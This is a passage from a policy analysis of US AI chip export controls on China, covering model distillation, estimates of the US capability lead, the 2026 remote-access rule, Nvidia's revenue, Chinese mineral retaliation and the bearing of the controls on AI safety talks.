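| April | White House | A memorandum accuses foreign actors of unauthorized distillation campaigns |
| July | Michael Kratsios | Moonshot distilled an American model to make Kimi K3 |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months; Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions |

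OpenAI and Google also published evidence of such campaigns in February, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. The American companies compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also advocates strict export controls. Still, there is some Chinese evidence that the practice is common. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 in which researchers describe how they distill leading models, sometimes without permission.

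Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that the effect of distillation is oversold. On this view, data from a stronger model is an efficient way to give a new model basic reasoning skills, but most Chinese progress comes from elsewhere and would continue without it. The White House memorandum discounted distillation for a different reason, arguing that distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responds that this is no longer consistently true and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

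American developers have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk reports that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some of these resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding skills, because a customer can still see each file the model edits and each test it runs.

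The new measures are an imperfect test of Beren's claim because the rule on remote access arrived at almost the same time. If distillation is as important as others think, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year, but a wider gap in 2027 won't alone show whether the measures or the rule caused it.

### Estimating the effect of the controls

The simplest way to measure the effect would be to compare the gap before and after October 2022, but the main data series begin in 2023. Chinese developers were already behind before the controls. Huawei's PanGu-α, a Chinese language model comparable in size to GPT-3, appeared in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. BIS tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, yet the UK AI Security Institute found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025. The use of rented chips and distillation and the age of the chip stockpiles also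 changed over this period, so the narrowing doesn't show that the controls had no effect.

Researchers therefore estimate how large a lead an advantage in computing power should produce. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress calculated that the leading American developers' sixteenfold advantage should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

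80,000 Hours describes the effect of distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That follows if the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' computing power:

lead in months = 13 × log(ratio) ÷ log(16)

Each doubling of the ratio then adds 3.25 months, and a factor of four is worth 6.5. The same formula gives a rough idea of what the controls might be worth, on the assumption that distillation always wins back half of the lead:

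| Computing power of leading Chinese developers | American advantage | Lead from computing power | Gap after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present amount | 32 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| The present amount | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Twice the present amount | 8 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| Four times the present amount | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3 months |

If the controls have halved leading Chinese developers' computing power from what it would otherwise be, they account for between one and two months of today's gap. If they have cut it to a quarter, they account for about three months. The effect would be twice as large without distillation. These figures are an illustration based on the institute's numbers, and nobody knows how much the controls have actually reduced computing power. They show how a large shortage of chips can lead to a fairly small delay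 in models.

The institute's 13-month estimate is uncertain. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a sixteenfold advantage equals about 21 months of growth. An estimate of 13 months would fit growth of about thirteenfold a year, which would include better methods as well as more chips. The institute's estimate for distillation is based on little evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leaders is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies can also buy training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning more cheaply a few months after the leaders do.

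### What the remote-access rule might add

ChinaTalk has also modeled the effect of the November 2026 rule on renting chips, which came too late to have affected the present gap. The model estimates how long the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The result depends mostly on how much of China's rented computing power the rule actually stops. For every 10 percentage points, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. This share is the largest unknown in the model and explains about half of the spread in its results. It depends on how much the rule covers, how many licenses BIS grants and how much leaks through front companies. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all of the large rented clusters that researchers know about.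 An example shows how quickly the other factors reduce the effect:

| | Strict enforcement | Loose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rented computing power covered | 95% | 50%, after a broad exemption for recommender systems |
| Share of that for which BIS refuses licenses | 80% | 50% |
| Share of refused computing power that doesn't leak | 75% | 75% |
| Rented computing power stopped | 57% | 19% |
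| Delay by the end of 2028 | About 6 months | About 2 months |

The percentages in the example are invented but plausible. A six-month outcome requires BIS to refuse most applications and catch most front companies. In the first weeks after the rule, it was unclear whether the Commerce Department intended to do either.

ChinaTalk expects a delay in computing power to cause a smaller delay in model capabilities, because Chinese developers could still use distillation, published research and perhaps stolen model weights. But running a copied model for many users also takes chips, and the rule's limit is low enough to restrict that.

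The model also leaves out the rule's limits on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers, which could make the rule more effective. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu. If those pauses last, Chinese companies will lose some of the chips they had expected to use in place of rented ones.

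## What do the controls cost, and could they backfire?

The controls have cost Nvidia most of its direct AI chip sales in China, but its growth elsewhere has far exceeded that loss. The bigger risks are political. China has used its control over critical minerals to press Washington into restraint, several friendly countries now need American permission to buy chips, and the dispute could make it harder for the two governments to agree on AI safety.

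### Lost sales

Jensen Huang has made the commercial case against the controls most persistently. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called them a failure, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by TRT Global. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%, and Huang argued that the restrictions had given talented Chinese companies more energy and more government support. That year he also told investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In written remarks to lawmakers on 1 December 2026, he repeated that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry. He accepted that national security requires some limits.

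Nvidia's H20 sales in China, worth almost $18 billion before the license requirement of April 2025, had nearly stopped by that autumn. The company still reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier.

| Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Data-center revenue | 107.6 |
| Increase in that revenue over the previous quarter | About 19 |
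| Three months' sales in a $50 billion-a-year market | 12.5 |
| Licensed chip sales to China | 2.4 |
| All operating expenses, including research | 9.2 |
| Share repurchases and dividends | 28.1 |

Nvidia's data-center revenue therefore grew more in three months than the whole Chinese market Huang described would have added. That market has probably grown since 2025, but Nvidia would not have won all of it. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the company expects total revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, with no data-center computing revenue from China.

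Nvidia's fast growth alone doesn't prove that other customers took the chips China would have bought, because with unlimited supply Nvidia would have sold to both. But supply has been tight. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales also makes exporters certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, a condition that would be pointless if chips were plentiful. When factories are full, each chip sold to China is one fewer for other customers, so Nvidia loses little revenue by not selling there. The H20 was different because Nvidia designed it for China and probably couldn't have sold it elsewhere at the same price.

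Some of the replacement revenue may also have come from Chinese demand. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year, while sales to smaller AI clouds and to industrial and enterprise customers rose 195%. The second group probably includes the Asian cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk suggests that Nvidia sought business from those companies, and from China itself, because it feared depending on a few big customers. The largest cloud companies still account for 56% of its data-center revenue. The November 2026 rule on renting could therefore reduce sales that the earlier controls had only moved to other countries.

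Opponents of the controls also argue that revenue from legal sales pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. This is hard to believe of Nvidia, which paid its shareholders three times its operating expenses in the quarter. The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking equipment. China spent about $50 billion on such equipment in 2024, much of it with foreign suppliers, and a toolmaker that loses Chinese orders may not have other buyers ready to replace them.

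Huang also claims, more broadly, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected this in a January 2026 blog post, arguing that China would develop its own chips "one way or another" and that American sales would only give it a boost in the meantime. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang wants to sell to Chinese AI developers and Anthropic competes with them.

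Beijing's actions mostly support Amodei's argument. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of H200s that Washington had licensed, so Huawei had a protected market even when the United States was willing to sell. Investors, however, evidently saw some truth in both arguments, expecting BIS's rule on remote access to hurt China's AI companies and help its chip factories. On 17 November, the day after the rule was released, shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). So far, the limits on supply have mattered more than the extra demand (see the section on Chinese chipmaking).

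### Chinese retaliation

China dominates the supply of several minerals that American manufacturers need for semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, much as the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025. China is also the leading producer of germanium metal.

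Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a Voice of America report, gives the sequence of China's measures:

| Date | China's action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter reviews for graphite | The Biden administration widened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
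| April 2025 | Restricted exports of seven rare earth elements | President Trump announced global tariffs |
| October 2025 | Broadened the rare earth restrictions | Months of trade disputes |
| November 2025 | Suspended the minerals ban and the additional rare earth controls | Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea |
| November 2026 | Extended both suspensions, to January 2027 | BIS restricted remote access, and the leaders met in Shenzhen |

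Only the December 2024 ban was clearly a response to chip controls. China adopted the April 2025 restrictions, on metals used in powerful magnets, during a fight over tariffs, so not all the damage they did can be attributed to the chip rules. Still, *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times, says China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. American officials now have to consider these mineral controls whenever they tighten the chip rules.

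The suspension also leaves some restrictions in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America that exporters still need licenses and that the separate ban on sales to the US military remains in force.

Beijing responded harshly to the November 2026 rule, at least in public. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way". Both outlets are run by the state or the Communist Party. On the day BIS released the rule, Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026)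 suggested that China might again use rare earths to retaliate.

China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension of its minerals ban end as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The same day, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. Trump had helped Huang get his job back at Nvidia the day before, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called a "huge victory" for China. Wilder also thought Beijing had probably planned the extension earlier and only brought forward the announcement.

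China's restraint may not last. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that the response would depend on how much the rule hurts Chinese companies, and few of them know the extent of the harm yet. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get licenses. The trade truce and the pause on additional rare earth controls end on 10 January, and the minerals suspension ends on 27 January, so Beijing must decide whether to renew all three before it sees which licenses BIS grants.

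If China does retaliate in January, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the controls were the reason. On 25 November the US announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond to that as well.

Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China could also put pressure on American multinationals through regulatory reviews and limits on access to its market. Boeing and other companies with large Chinese orders have much more to lose there than Nvidia, which already forecasts no data-center computing sales in China.

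### Strain on partner countries

The United States relies on other governments to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China, but companies in those countries bear many of the costs.

Under the November rule, a supplier needs a license to send H100s to a Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia, but only has to file reports to send them to an American company's data center in the same business park, even if neither company has Chinese customers. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* describes the exemption for American companies. The same difference applies in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Malaysian operator could reasonably complain that a rule against smuggling also favors its American competitors.

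Chris McGuire, the former US official, defended the choice of countries on ChinaTalk. He said the four Southeast Asian countries all ranked among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, with Singapore third and Malaysia fourth. He presumed that BIS added Brazil because of the large data centers being built there for ByteDance and others. His ranking shows that the region was buying far more chips than its own economies would explain. But much of the excess went to data centers that rented chips to Chinese companies, which was lawful on the usual reading of the rules, so the ranking doesn't measure smuggling.

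McGuire also expects smugglers to move to other countries, perhaps Nepal or Bhutan. He wants the US government to be able to see, and possibly veto, any AI chip purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars anywhere in the world. Such a rule would be harder to evade, but it would revive part of the objection that sank the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025 Nvidia called that rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would squander America's technological lead, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

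Southeast Asian governments have not openly resisted the controls so far. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that Malaysia and Singapore have increased their scrutiny of AI hardware shipments. These governments have few alternatives to American chips, since Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

Some of the burden on Asian buyers came from Nvidia before the November license requirement existed. In July 2026, Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data center operators that more than half of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

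For Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, the costs come mostly from chipmaking. Japanese and Dutch toolmakers lose the sales that their own governments' controls block. Samsung and SK Hynix depend on annual American licenses to equip their factories in China, so a refusal could damage two of the few suppliers of the memory that Nvidia needs.

American lawmakers have proposed the Match Act, which would press these allies to go further and stop servicing the chipmaking machines that Chinese factories already own, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times. Those machines are the main weakness in the equipment controls, and they wear out without maintenance. But maintenance contracts bring in money for years after a sale, and a government that ordered its companies to end them would be taking a more openly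 anti-Chinese position than its current rules require. It would also risk a ban on mineral exports like the one China imposed on the United States.

So far, any resentment has not cost the United States the cooperation of Japan or the Netherlands on equipment.

### Chip rules in the trade talks

American officials justify the controls on national security grounds, but since 2025 the controls have also been part of trade bargaining with China. Bloomberg describes a tacit understanding behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China allowed exports of critical minerals to the United States.

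| Talks | Outcome | Chip policy at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | A trade agreement | BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, and China said the warning seriously undermined the agreement |
| Busan, October 2025 | A truce, after which China suspended its minerals ban | Trump allowed H200 sales in December |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A joint Board of Trade | BIS had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for China |
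| Washington, September 2026 | Truce extended to 10 January 2027, plans to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an AI dialogue | China had begun to admit H200s in August |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | According to China, a promise of more cooperation on AI | The remote-access rule took effect the same day |

The outcomes come from The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Two events in the same row may be unrelated, but the connection is clearer in some cases. In mid-2025, for example, the administration dropped its license requirement for chip design software as part of a trade truce.

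Supporters of this approach can point to what the United States received, since the minerals ban has been on hold for a year. They can also argue that a control Washington could never relax would be useless in a negotiation. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told their Chinese counterpart in early November that rare earth magnets were not arriving in the expected volume or at the expected pace.

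In exchange for the truce, the United States also tightened its controls less. BIS added no companies to its Entity List for more than a year after October 2025. McGuire called the November rule the first sign of life in export controls in about 18 months. If the tacit understanding explains that gap, China used its leverage over minerals to gain a year without new listings, during which smuggling and renting grew.

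Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics noted that Washington presented the November rule as closing loopholes rather than adding restrictions, which would make it consistent with the bargain. China didn't accept that description, and its commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from the leaders' consensus.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen and avoided a public quarrel over the rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump. Xi said that disagreements the two sides couldn't settle at once "should be managed constructively". The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Chinese officials saw the rule as the product of divisions within the administration and so had a reason to stay close to Trump. The two leaders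 expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A control deters less if it might disappear after the next summit. A cloud company in Johor deciding whether to drop ByteDance, or a bank deciding whether to finance it, has to guess if the rule will survive. Julian Gewirtz, a China official in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, partly to signal that it would last. He worried that Trump, speaking that morning, had seemed unaware that his administration had just issued it.

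Several bills in Congress would limit the president's freedom to trade the controls away. The AI Overwatch Act, for example, would let lawmakers block individual licenses. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which gives Republican leaders a reason to put their own version into the annual defense bill first. Lawmakers are also asking whether companies have bargained over the controls. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed to Nvidia's reported $25 million gift toward the White House ballroom, which he says came months before Trump approved H200 sales. The timing doesn't establish that the gift influenced the decision.

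### Whether the controls make AI safer

Some supporters of the controls argue that a large lead over China lets American developers delay a dangerous model to test it without being overtaken, whereas with a small lead any delay looks risky.

By the earlier estimates, the best Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and perhaps nine counting models that American companies have not yet released. If the controls account for one to three of the seven months, the lead would be four to six months without them. A six-month pause would use up that whole lead, while with the controls about a month would remain.

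This calculation probably understates the value of chips during a pause, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep improving at the same rate. Part of their progress comes from studying and copying American models. Once they had caught up with the last model released before the pause, they would have to find further improvements themselves. That takes many more chips for experiments, so a shortage would slow them more than it does now.

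A lead makes it safer to slow down, but someone still has to choose to do so. The politicians who support the controls most strongly often describe AI as a race that the United States must win. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the banking committee, opened its hearing with Huang on 3 December by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He added that sitting the race out was not an option. If that view prevails, American companies would use their lead to get further ahead.

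Opponents argue that the controls feed the AI race and make an agreement with China harder. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than anything else except perhaps Taiwan. Wong said that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that its timeline had accelerated. The two governments were due to hold their first AI safety dialogue around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and Bloomberg expected the hardware dispute to affect it.

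But the controls did not prevent that dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to improve communication about AI risks, nearly four years after the first chip restrictions. Two months later, and three days after BIS released one of its toughest rules, China announced the promise of further cooperation on AI. These are only promises to talk, and neither government has offered to limit what its companies train. The controls might matter more in a negotiation over such limits, where China could demand their removal in exchange for its agreement.

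The controls could also make such limits harder to verify. Each government would need to know roughly how many chips the other had. Outside estimates of China's total already range from about 2 million to 6 million H100-equivalents, partly because smugglers hide what they deliver and buyers have reasons to hide what they own. Licensed sales leave records that inspectors could use, much as Congress could use the BIS tables of approved buyers. But a larger legal trade would give China more of the chips that an agreement would be meant to limit.
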